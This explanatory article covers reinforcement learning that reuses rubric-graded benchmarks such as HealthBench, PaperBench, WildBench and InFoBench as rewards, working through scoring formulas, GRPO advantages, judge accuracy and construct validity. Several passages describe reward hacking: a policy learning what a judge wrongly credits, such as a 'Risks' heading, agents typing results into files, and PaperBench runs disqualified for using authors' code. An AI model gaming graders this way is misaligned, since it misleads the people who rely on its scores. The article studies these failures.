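# Rubric-graded benchmarks reused as reinforcement-learning training signals

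## How a rubric score is computed and turned into a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading the answer to one task, usually with points for each criterion. Teachers have long marked essays this way, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. Language-model benchmarks use rubrics for tasks that can be answered well in many different ways. A second language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Since 2025 many research groups have also used rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the ones that scored well. Models trained this way usually do better on rubric benchmarks afterwards, but it is harder to establish how much of the improvement reflects better answers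 and how much only a closer fit to the rubric.

### Criteria in place of an answer key

A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but no comparable check exists for replies to "My baby has a fever", one of the prompts in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). Two sound replies may not share a sentence, and a completely accurate reply can still make the one thing the parent needs to know hard to find.

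A rubric breaks the overall judgement into small statements that a reader can check one at a time. Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each dimension of quality, such as accuracy or clarity, and an atomic rubric gives a yes or no for each of many narrow statements. Reinforcement learning usually uses atomic rubrics, which researchers often call checklists when the items are yes/no questions.

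Each criterion has a number of points, or weight, that reflects how much it matters, and a negative weight marks a fault. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reprints a rubric from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. The rubric grades answers to a user who asks in French whether a tetanus booster is due after five years or ten. An answer earns 8 points if it clarifies which part of the world the user is in. It loses 6 if it gives the five-year rule for injuries without naming the country where the rule applies, and 8 if it recommends a booster every three to five years for the general population.

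The judge receives the user's message, the answer and the criteria, and returns a short explanation and a "true" or "false" for each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) prints in full a grading prompt with rules for awkward cases. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them, though examples that follow "such as" are optional. A criterion that describes a fault is marked "true" when the fault is present, so "true" then counts against the answer.

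Mahmoud and colleagues put the whole list into one call to the judge, whereas *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a separate call for each criterion. The choice seems to matter little for accuracy. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical answers one criterion at a time, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The choice matters more for computing time. Ye and colleagues had about 11 criteria per prompt, 4 answers per prompt and 32 prompts per training step, so each step required roughly 1,400 verdicts before the model could learn from it. With a separate model as judge, computing rewards took about 254 of the 390 seconds of an early step.

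### From verdicts to one number

Training needs a single number for each answer, and aggregation is the rule that computes it from the verdicts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. In explicit aggregation, a fixed formula adds up the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole list of criteria and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10, weighing the criteria itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that explicit aggregation by weighted sum is the most common choice. Two versions of it are in use.

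The first version, which Ye and colleagues use, divides the net points by the most an answer could earn:

**score = (points for criteria met, minus penalties incurred) ÷ (sum of all positive points), clipped to the range 0–1**

Clipping changes any negative score to 0. Ye and colleagues print two tetanus answers. One meets only the −6 criterion, so it scores −6/8, or −0.75, which is clipped to 0. The other meets only the +8 criterion and scores 1.

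The second version, which Mahmoud and colleagues state, gives credit for every penalty the answer avoids and divides by all the points at stake, whatever their sign:

**score = (points for positive criteria met + size of penalties avoided) ÷ (sum of the absolute values of all weights)**

This score is always between 0 and 1, so it needs no clipping. The two formulas are the same when a rubric has no negative weights, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data. Gunjal and colleagues get much the same effect as the second formula by phrasing each pitfall as something to achieve ("The response avoids misinformation") and giving it a positive weight of 0.9. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

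This invented example illustrates both formulas. A user writes that their father has sudden chest pain that spreads to his arm. Answer A only tells the user to call emergency services. Answer B is longer and more informative but doesn't mention calling anyone.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the user to call emergency services | +10 | met | not met |
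| Lists the warning signs of a heart attack | +5 | not met | met |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +5 | not met | met |
| Names common risk factors | +3 | not met | met |
| Advises waiting to see whether the pain passes | −8 | not met | not met |
| **First formula** | | 10/23 = 0.43 | 13/23 = 0.57 |
| **Second formula** | | 18/31 = 0.58 | 21/31 = 0.68 |

B wins under both formulas because, in a sum, several easy criteria can make up for a vital one that the answer misses. Choosing better weights would not necessarily help. A would win only if the first criterion were worth more than 13 points, but HealthBench's scale runs only from −10 to +10, as restated in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

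The two formulas do give different results for bad answers. Suppose a third answer lists the warning signs (+5) but advises waiting (−8), and a fourth is so vague that it meets no criterion, positive or negative. The first formula gives both answers 0, because the third answer's net score of −3 is clipped to 0. The second formula gives the harmful answer 5/31, or 0.16, and the vague one 8/31, or 0.26. The vague answer gets about a quarter of the maximum score for saying nothing wrong, so a reward of, say, 0.5 reflects different performance under the two formulas.

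Training and testing can also clip scores at different points. Shi and colleagues explain that HealthBench allows a single conversation to have a negative score and clips only the average over all conversations. Ye and colleagues clip each answer's score during training. Once an answer's score has reached 0, making the answer worse therefore brings no further penalty in training, but it would still lower the benchmark average.

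### Group Relative Policy Optimization

To update the model from a score, most work on rubrics uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. GRPO is the most common method in a table of 19 systems in Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), where eight systems use it unmodified. Rubrics can also be used with other algorithms. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes them as a possible "drop-in replacement" for the reward in any algorithm of the same family.

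GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt, using the group's average score as the baseline. PPO, an older method, gets its baseline by training a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained, to predict how good a result to expect. GRPO saves the memory and computation that this second network would need.

1. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt. Ye and colleagues sample 4, Gunjal and colleagues 16, and the original work on mathematics sampled 64.
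2. The judge checks every answer against the rubric, and the formula turns the verdicts into a score.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. The outcome is the answer's advantage.
4. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

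Two mechanisms keep a single round from changing the policy too much. The algorithm compares each token's new probability with its old one and, at a typical setting, stops rewarding changes of more than 20 per cent in either direction. Many set-ups also penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Mahmoud and colleagues use a small penalty of this kind, while Ye and colleagues leave it out.

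If answers A and B are the whole group, their mean score under the first formula is 0.50. A scores 0.065 below the mean and B 0.065 above it. The standard deviation is also 0.065, so A's advantage is −1 and B's is +1. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation would give −0.71 and +0.71.) The update then makes every token of B more probable and every token of A less probable, including those that tell the user to call emergency services, because the algorithm has no record of which sentence earned which points.

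Adding a better answer to the group can turn B's advantage from positive to negative, even though B's text and score stay the same. If the group also includes an answer C that meets all four positive criteria and avoids the penalty, C scores 1 and the mean rises to 0.67. The advantages become −0.96 for A, −0.42 for B and +1.38 for C. This can only happen if the policy writes something like C. As long as its samples look like A and B, the training signal favours B.

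Switching between the two scoring formulas doesn't change the advantages of A and B, because only comparisons within the group count. Write S for an answer's net points, P for the sum of the positive points and N for the total size of the penalties. Before clipping, the first formula is S/P and the second is (S + N)/(P + N). P and N are fixed for a given prompt, so the second score is the first multiplied by one positive constant plus another constant. Subtracting the mean removes the added constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier. The same is true for any group in which clipping has not changed a score.

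If all the answers in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. For this reason, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* requires a rubric reward to vary whenever the answers differ in quality, and to keep partial credit instead of reducing it to pass or fail. The training set-up in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation, which avoids dividing by zero when the scores are all equal.

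Small differences, however, can produce large updates. Suppose seven of eight answers tie and the eighth is credited with one more criterion. Its advantage is about 2.65 whether that criterion is worth 3 points or 10, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. The advantage is just as large if the judge gave the extra credit by mistake.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division by the standard deviation as one of two biases in GRPO, because it makes a prompt's influence depend on how much its scores vary. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a group that splits seven to one. With scores of 1 and 0, the division multiplies differences from the mean by about 3, compared with 2 for an even split. The other bias comes from averaging over the length of each answer, which spreads the penalty for a long bad answer over more tokens,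 so each token receives less of it. A variant named Dr. GRPO drops the division and corrects the averaging. The choice of scoring formula then matters again, since the gap between A and B is 0.13 under the first formula and 0.10 under the second.

### How rubric rewards differ from the alternatives

Before rubrics, the usual reward for open-ended tasks came from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of pairs or small sets of answers. It returns one number without an explanation, whereas with a rubric anyone can look up which criteria an answer passed and how much each counted. The human comparisons are also noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the people who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time. Gunjal and colleagues add that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

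*Tulu 3* (2024) uses exact answer checking, in which a fixed function compares the model's answer with the known one and gives a set reward if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues treat this as the special case of a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. The formula is the same, but with rubric rewards a language model decides whether an answer meets a criterion, so the rewards are, as *Autorubric* (2026) notes, "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable". Mahmoud and colleagues accordingly treat the rubric score as a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. The score can misrepresent that quality if the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, or if the rubric leaves out something that matters.

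## How HealthBench, PaperBench, WildBench and InFoBench grade answers

How serious these two problems are depends on who wrote the criteria and how well the judge applies them. This section covers four benchmarks whose rubrics or methods researchers have since reused for training. HealthBench tests health advice, PaperBench tests whether models can replicate machine-learning research, WildBench tests how models handle requests people make to chatbots, and InFoBench tests whether models follow detailed instructions. All four appeared in 2024 or 2025. The model scores from those years are long out of date, but they still help show how each benchmark works as a measurement.

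### Tasks and criteria

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) has the most natural tasks, drawn from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between real users and chatbots. The researchers removed conversations that were very short, very long, toxic or not in English, and kept only one per device. Three language models rated the difficulty of each task, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They picked 1,500 of the rest at random and removed the nonsensical ones, leaving 1,024. In one task, the user asks for a "beautiful and poetic" essay on the G20 summit, more than 1,200 words long, with plenty of data and some ancient Indian references.

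Language models also drafted WildBench's checklists. The researchers combined suggestions from GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus into 5 to 10 questions per task and reviewed them by hand. Most of the questions for the G20 essay restate the user's requirements, such as the word count, but one asks whether the essay has a clear and logical structure.

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions, which serve as the grading criteria. One expert wrote the questions for each instruction, and a second had to agree that each question was clear and tested a single thing. About half of the instructions come from earlier work and form an Easy Set, which averages 2.7 questions per instruction. The rest are new and form a Hard Set, which averages 6.3.

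One instruction in InFoBench's Hard set asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. It has eight grading questions, some of which overlap. A reply with nine reviews fails both the question about the total and the one about having five of each kind. The questions cover only what the instruction explicitly asks for. Qin and colleagues excluded truthfulness and harmlessness, so a reply can invent facts and still get full marks.

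For HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians across 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Completeness accounts for 39 per cent of the criteria, accuracy for 33 per cent, awareness of context (such as asking for missing information) for 16 per cent, clear communication for 8 per cent, and following the user's instructions for 4 per cent. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models generated most of the conversations, and that some of the prompts came from search queries or from red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad answers). Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark in a public collection hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute, instead describes the conversations as real.

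The rubrics give so much weight to completeness that they probably favour answers that cover a lot of ground. Physicians who wrote answers without AI help averaged 0.13, below the 0.16 of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar on their Chinese benchmark, where hospital physicians' answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria per case. The criteria may describe a more exhaustive answer than a doctor would normally write. The physicians may also have spent less time on their answers than they would with a real patient.

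*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has the largest tasks. It gives a research paper to an AI agent, a model that can write and run programs by itself, and the agent must write code from scratch that reproduces the paper's results. The 20 papers were highlights of ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The OpenAI researchers excluded papers that needed several machines, closed models or new data from human participants. They then asked 42 authors to help write a rubric, and 20 agreed. Each rubric took weeks to write. The team kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 criteria.

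### From verdicts to a score

HealthBench divides an answer's net points by the sum of its positive points, which is the first of the two formulas above. Shi and colleagues add that every conversation counts equally in the final average, whether it has 5 criteria or 25. InFoBench instead pools all the questions:

**score = questions answered "yes" ÷ all questions in the benchmark**

InFoBench pools the questions from all instructions, so instructions with more questions count for more. If a model passes 2 of 2 questions on one instruction and 4 of 8 on another, it scores 6/10, or 0.60, whereas an average over instructions would give 0.75. The Hard Set makes up half of the instructions but 69 per cent of the score. A training reward has to grade one answer at a time, so training on these questions would optimise the average over instructions, which differs somewhat from the benchmark's own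 score.

PaperBench arranges its criteria in a tree. The judge gives a verdict only on the leaves, the criteria at the ends of the branches, and each branch then receives the weighted average of what lies below it. There are 3,674 leaves for code development (the code looks correct), 4,076 for execution (the code has run) and 566 for result match (the output agrees with the paper). This invented tree for a small paper has three branches with weights of 2, 3 and 1:

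| Branch | Leaf | Type | Weight | Verdict | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method (2) | Code for the new loss function | code | 1 | met | 1/6 |
| | Code for the training loop | code | 1 | met | 1/6 |
| Main experiment (3) | Code for the comparison with the old method | code | 1 | met | 1/8 |
| | The comparison has run on every dataset | execution | 1 | met | 1/8 |
| | The new method wins by the reported margin | result | 2 | not met | 1/4 |
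| Extra test (1) | Code for a version without the new loss | code | 1 | met | 1/24 |
| | That version has run | execution | 1 | not met | 1/24 |
| | Accuracy falls as reported | result | 2 | not met | 1/12 |

The method branch scores 1. The main experiment scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and the extra test scores 1/4 = 0.25. The total is (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25)/6 = 0.625.

The last column gives the same score using each leaf's share of the total, which is its share of its branch times the branch's share of the tree. The reported margin, for example, is worth 2/4 × 3/6, or a quarter. Adding up the shares of the leaves that the submission met gives 0.625 again. A tree is therefore equivalent to a flat rubric with these shares as weights, but authors can add detail to part of a tree without changing that part's weight. If they split the training loop into twenty finer leaves under one heading,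 the loop would still be worth a sixth of the total, whereas splitting an InFoBench question in two doubles its weight. Papers also count equally, however long their rubrics are. One rubric has 1,963 leaves, nearly a quarter of all those in PaperBench, and another has 69, but each paper counts for a twentieth of the final score.

Under all these formulas, an answer can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting many minor ones, as in the chest-pain example. Zheng and colleagues object that an average can reward "scattered partial correctness". Their alternative gives no credit until an answer meets 10 of its 30 criteria, then 1/21 for each criterion from the tenth onwards. Eleven leading models each met an average of 40 to 52 per cent of the criteria, but scored only 18 to 33 per cent with the threshold. An answer could still miss a vital criterion and score well, since all 30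 count the same. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

WildBench's judge reads the checklist questions, writes down the answer's strengths and weaknesses, and gives it a single mark from 1 to 10 rather than adding up a score for each question. This is much like the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues describe. Lin and colleagues subtract 5 from the mark and double the result, so that a borderline answer scores 0. They tell the judge to use the checklist as a guide but add, "do not limit your assessment to the checklist". The judge can therefore lower the mark for a fault that no question mentions, but readers then can't work out the reason for the mark from the checklist.

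WildBench's second score, WB-Reward, compares two models' answers to the same task. An answer earns 1 if it is much better than the other, 0.5 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −0.5 or −1 if it is slightly or much worse. The final score is the average over comparisons with three models of different strengths. Because judges tend to prefer long answers, a slight win counts as a tie if the winning answer is more than 500 characters longer. This rule doesn't apply to clear wins or to the 1-to-10 score.

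The evidence that this rule helps is thin. Lin and colleagues chose 500 characters because it gave the best match with human votes, but across 14 models the correlation rose only from 0.973 to 0.976. They also note that Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B wrote answers of about the same length but ranked 33rd and 5th. This shows that length alone doesn't determine rank, but a model might still gain by writing more. Answer length by itself had a correlation of 0.55 with the human votes, so a score could favour long answers and still agree with the voters quite well.

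### How well the judges agree with people

Qin and colleagues tested InFoBench's judge, an early version of GPT-4, on 50 instructions with answers from five models. Three experts answered the same yes/no questions, and their majority answer counted as correct. GPT-4 matched it 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for paid crowd workers. GPT-4 cost $19, and the experts cost about $1,400.

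The test also supports using yes/no questions in general. When the experts marked each answer from 1 to 5, their agreement about which of two models had done better was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With yes/no questions, it rose to 0.53. The experts still disagreed noticeably on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Some of these questions were inherently vague, such as whether a title is "appealing".

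How often the judge correctly ranks two answers to the same prompt is more informative for GRPO training. Rankings based on GPT-4's verdicts matched those based on the experts' for 59 per cent of pairs and reversed them for 3 per cent. For the other 38 per cent, one had a tie and the other had a winner. False winners are harmful in training because a single mistaken verdict can produce a full-sized update. The pairs in this test came from different models. Answers from a single policy are likely to be more alike, which would make true ties more common.

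Many of GPT-4's mistakes came from grading too generously. When an instruction asked for a random string of exactly 20 characters, GPT-4 accepted a 17-character string that the answer described as having 20. It also gave an answer credit for including the tenant's name when the answer merely repeated a request for an eviction notice. InFoBench's judge never receives the instruction, which may have contributed to these mistakes. It gets any accompanying text, the answer and the questions one after another, because Qin and colleagues assumed that the questions already covered everything the instruction required.

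A newer version of GPT-4 scored all six models in the main comparison 4 to 6 points lower but ranked them in the same order. Qin and colleagues couldn't explain the drop.

PaperBench's judge has a harder job, because nobody can be sure that code works just by reading it. Starace and colleagues therefore require a script that produces all the results, and run it on a fresh machine after the agent has finished. The judge then sees different files for each type of leaf:

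- For code development, it sees the source code and the script but not the log of the run.
- For execution, it sees the log as well.
- For result match, it sees the script, the log and the files that the run created or changed, but not the source code.

This makes it possible to tell real results from numbers the agent typed into a file. Without a script, the submission in the table above would still score 0.5 entirely for code that nobody had run.

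PaperBench's judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades one leaf of the rubric at a time. It receives the paper, notes from the paper's author, the preceding criteria and the most relevant files. To test the judge, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared their verdicts with its own. It achieved an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines precision (the share of credited leaves that deserve credit) with recall (the share of deserving leaves that receive it). The larger model o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, compared with $66 for o3-mini.

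The judge's F1 varied by type of leaf, from 0.94 for result match to 0.82 for execution and 0.72 for code development. The low score for code is a problem for PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that skips the run and grades only the code leaves, because it relies entirely on the verdicts that the judge gets wrong most often. Code-Dev also gives full marks to the submission in the table. For o1, scores on Code-Dev and on the full test had a correlation of 0.48, so one accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. On the full test, o1 earned 43 per cent of the credit for code, 4.5 per cent for execution and nothing for matching results. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a "preliminary noisy indication" of full performance.

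HealthBench includes a test for judges, with 60,896 examples that each pair a fixed answer and a criterion with physicians' verdicts. The judge's task is to match the majority verdict. Its score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't do well by marking every criterion "met". The original judge is GPT-4.1. A smaller part of the benchmark, HealthBench Consensus, has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria on which physicians strongly agreed. The section on human experts covers how far physicians disagree about the rest.

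Other groups often grade HealthBench with a different judge, which changes the scores, so a score means little unless the judge is named. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o mini, a small model. With that judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 on the full benchmark instead of the published 0.16, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.32. On a sample of 250 conversations, o3 scored 0.51 instead of 0.60. The largest change was on HealthBench Hard, a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 0.02 to 0.21. Sampling may explain some of these differences, but the standard errors are only about 0.02. Low scores rose and the highest fell, as one would expect from a judge that makes more mistakes in both directions.

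Lin and colleagues also checked WildBench by comparing its ranking of models with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Across 14 models, the correlation with the votes was 0.94 for the 1-to-10 score and at least 0.97 for the pairwise score. In a separate comparison, the correlation for the 1-to-10 score was 0.925 when the judge used the checklist and 0.905 when it didn't, a small gain for so few models. The researchers also tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-Large as judges and got very similar rankings.

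These results are good for a leaderboard but are weak evidence that WildBench would work well as a reward. Errors on single answers largely cancel out over 1,024 tasks, so a judge can rank models well and still often prefer the worse of two answers from the same model. In training, systematic errors don't cancel this way, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly prefers.

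### Protection against overfitting

Starace and colleagues took the most precautions. The agent doesn't see the rubric and has to work out from the paper what to reproduce. It may not use the authors' own code, and the researchers disqualified 10 of 646 runs after searching the agents' logs. They released two extra papers for developers to practise on, and OpenAI keeps a further held-out set for internal use. They still say they can't rule out loopholes, and they leave testing with deliberately misleading submissions to others.

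Hiding the rubric works well for a single attempt but can fail under reinforcement learning. Although the policy normally doesn't see the criteria during training, each reward gives some information about them, and over thousands of attempts the policy can learn what earns credit.

WildBench's main protection is against developers accidentally training on its test prompts when they train on WildChat. The WildBench team arranged with the WildChat team to leave the chosen conversations out of the public WildChat data. They also planned regular updates and released two versions within three months. However, a subset of the tasks and the method for writing checklists are public, so anyone can apply the method to other WildChat conversations and train on tasks that closely resemble the test.

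Qin and colleagues published InFoBench's instructions together with the questions used to grade responses. HealthBench's conversations and criteria are also public, and neither Inspect Evals nor Zheng and colleagues mention a hidden part. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. A model trained on the other 4,000 would not have seen Hard's prompts, but it could have been trained on many of the same criteria word for word, because the 34 consensus criteria are used across 3,671 conversations, at least 2,671 of them outside Hard.

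### What training can reuse

A training run can borrow a benchmark's prompts, criteria, formula or judge prompt, separately or together.

| | Prompts | Criteria | Formula | Judge prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 5,000 public conversations | Mostly specific to one conversation; the 34 consensus criteria fit many | Works for one answer, but developers must decide where to clip | Works with any yes/no criterion |
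| PaperBench | 20 papers; each attempt is expensive | Specific to one paper | Works with any tree of criteria | Needs the paper, the code and the results of a run |
| WildBench | Public subset; other WildChat conversations are similar | Specific to one task, but models can draft new ones | The 1-to-10 mark works for one answer; WB-Reward needs a second answer | Works with any task and checklist |
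| InFoBench | 500 public instructions | Specific to one instruction; new ones need experts | Works for one answer | Works with any yes/no question about a text |

Scoring formulas and judge prompts are the easiest parts of a benchmark to reuse elsewhere. *TOWER* (2024) shows how separable they are, though in testing rather than training. It keeps InFoBench's instructions and questions, replaces the judge with the cheaper GPT-4-Turbo, and uses a language model to arrange each instruction's requirements in a tree.

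Cost is the main obstacle to training on PaperBench as it stands. Starace and colleagues estimated about $400 for one attempt by o1 and $66 for grading it. At those prices, a GRPO group of only four attempts at one paper would cost nearly $1,900. Code-Dev cuts the grading cost to $10 and needs no GPU, but training on it would reward code that looks right to the judge, whether or not it runs. The judge can also grade whole branches of the rubric at once. In a preliminary test on one submission, this cut the grading cost to a tenth and changed the score only slightly, though the researchers also saw cases where it worked badly.

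A single criterion can be enough to build a reward. In a guide to its fine-tuning service, OpenAI (2025) used the HealthBench Hard criterion that an answer should seek more context to reduce uncertainty. GPT-4.1 had met it in only 9 of 53 conversations. The guide replaces the yes/no verdict with a score from 0 to 10, so that a near miss gets partial credit. One answer that had failed the criterion but ended with a narrow follow-up question now scored 4.5. The algorithm can then learn from differences between answers that might all have been marked "no".

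A language model wrote the guide's 12 training prompts in the style of three HealthBench prompts, so they are new but not independent of HealthBench. The guide also uses those three HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1's answers and the marks those answers received, as worked examples in the judge's prompt.

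## What it means for training and testing to share one construct

A model can do well on prompts it has never seen even if it has learned mainly what one set of criteria and one judge reward. Recognising such cases requires distinguishing the score from the quality it is meant to measure. Most of the vocabulary for this distinction comes from psychologists, who faced the same problem earlier with tests of anxiety and intelligence.

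### Construct validity

A construct is a quality that a test should reflect but nobody can observe directly, such as the soundness of health advice. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that when no outside standard is fully adequate, testers have to ask whether a test measures its construct, a property called construct validity. Anyone who grades open-ended answers is in this position. If a perfect measure of good health advice existed, developers could train on it instead of a rubric.

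The evidence then has to come from a pattern of results. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test that supposedly measures how prone people are to anxiety should rise with sweating under threat of failure and with friends' ratings of tenseness, but not with social class or career plans. When two measures that should agree don't, either measure could be wrong, or the idea of the construct could be. The measure originally used as the standard may be the worse one. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched their sense of touch, and now they trust thermometers more than touch. So a rubric is not necessarily wrong when its scores differ from an expert's overall impression.

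Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a property of what people conclude from a score, rather than of the test. A high InFoBench score can be good evidence that a model follows instructions and poor evidence that its answers are good, since the questions ignore truthfulness. Messick describes two threats, both of which affect every test to some degree:

- **Construct underrepresentation:** the test is too narrow and leaves out part of what matters.
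- **Construct-irrelevant variance:** something outside the construct moves the score. Scores can come out too high, for example, when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test.

GPT-4 gave credit for a 17-character string that the answer described as having 20 characters, which is an example of the second threat. Consistent scores do not rule out the first threat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time while missing the same part of the construct.

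In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53 per cent of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review's sample ends too early to include HealthBench or PaperBench. Reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately.

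Bean and colleagues also explain how a benchmark can become a worse measure of an ability even if none of its items leak. Developers who work on a popular benchmark keep the techniques that raise its score, and over time those techniques fit the benchmark more closely than the ability it is meant to measure. Training on rubrics probably speeds this up, because every update selects for what the criteria reward. Yet the review's advice on contamination, to check for leaks and hold some items back, concerns only the test material.

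### Five things that training and testing can share

A training run and a test can have several things in common. This table lists them from the most direct to the least:

| What they share | Example | What would remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items (a prompt with its rubric) | Training on the same HealthBench conversations as the test | New prompts |
| Pool of prompts | WildBench tasks and other WildChat conversations | Prompts from another source |
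| Criteria or their authors | The 34 consensus criteria, which appear both inside and outside HealthBench Hard | Criteria that other people write independently |
| Formula | The same weighted sum | Another way of aggregating, or an overall comparison |
| Judge | One model grades both | Different judges, or people |

The usual precaution is to set some prompts aside at random for testing and train on the rest. The policy can't have memorised answers to the test prompts, so this deals with the first row of the table, but not the other four. The test prompts still come from the same pool, and the same people or model wrote their criteria, with the same habits. The scores still come from the same formula, with the same trade-offs, and the same judge, with the same blind spots.

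Suppose a judge gives credit for the criterion "explains the risks" whenever an answer has the heading "Risks". A policy that has learned to add the heading will gain as much on the held-out prompts as on the training prompts. Comparing the two sets shows that the habit carries over to new prompts, but not whether it makes answers better. The least direct kinds of sharing can do the most damage, because a weakness in the judge can raise scores on every item, while a memorised answer helps with only one.

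Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, removed the first two kinds of sharing and kept the other three. They trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from machine-learning papers, then tested it on papers that apply AI to the sciences. For both sets of papers, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rubrics from the same instructions, the score averaged the same five dimensions, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex was the judge. By Codex's scores, Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 per cent of tasks in the field it had trained on and on 60 per cent in the new field.

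Falck and colleagues also asked 20 people who had or were working towards a PhD to rank attempts without the rubric. These experts rated Faraday higher on attempts where the judge had found it better. This independently supports the judge's verdicts in those cases, because the experts relied on neither the rubric nor the judge. But the judge's scores defined the cases, so the result doesn't give a human estimate of the average gain.

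### Three parts of a measured gain

A simple identity separates the possible sources of a higher score:

**measured gain = gain in quality + (gain in criteria truly met − gain in quality) + (gain credited by the judge − gain in criteria truly met)**

The equation holds for any numbers because the measured gain is the gain that the judge credits, and everything else on the right cancels out. The first bracket is the rubric gap, where the policy meets more criteria but its answers don't improve to match. The second bracket is judge error, where the policy receives credit for criteria it doesn't meet.

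These invented scores show how it works, on the assumption that all three measures use the same scale from 0 to 1:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria met, according to the training judge | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Criteria truly met | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Quality | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

The measured gain of 0.30 consists of 0.06 in quality, 0.11 of rubric gap and 0.13 of judge error, so only a fifth of it is real improvement. If quality had fallen to 0.45 instead, the parts would be −0.05, 0.22 and 0.13, and the measured gain would still be 0.30. Readers of a paper that reports only the first row can't tell these cases apart. The rubric gap can also be negative if training improves answers in ways that no criterion mentions, and judge error can be negative if a strict judge misses real progress.

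A judge's error distorts the measured gain only if the error changes between the two tests. The judge in the table is too generous by 0.02 before training and by 0.15 afterwards, so it inflates the gain by 0.13. If it were too generous by 0.15 both times, the gain would be unaffected. Checking a judge on answers from ordinary models, as InFoBench and PaperBench did, therefore doesn't establish how accurate it will be on answers from a policy that has trained against it.

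Two comparisons can separate judge error from the rubric gap. To estimate judge error, researchers regrade the same answers with the same rubric but better judges. To estimate the rubric gap, they have equally good judges compare the answers from before and after training twice, once with the rubric and once without it. The comparison without the rubric also serves as the estimate of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues made both comparisons, using three frontier models from different companies as the better judges, and found both kinds of error in medicine and science.

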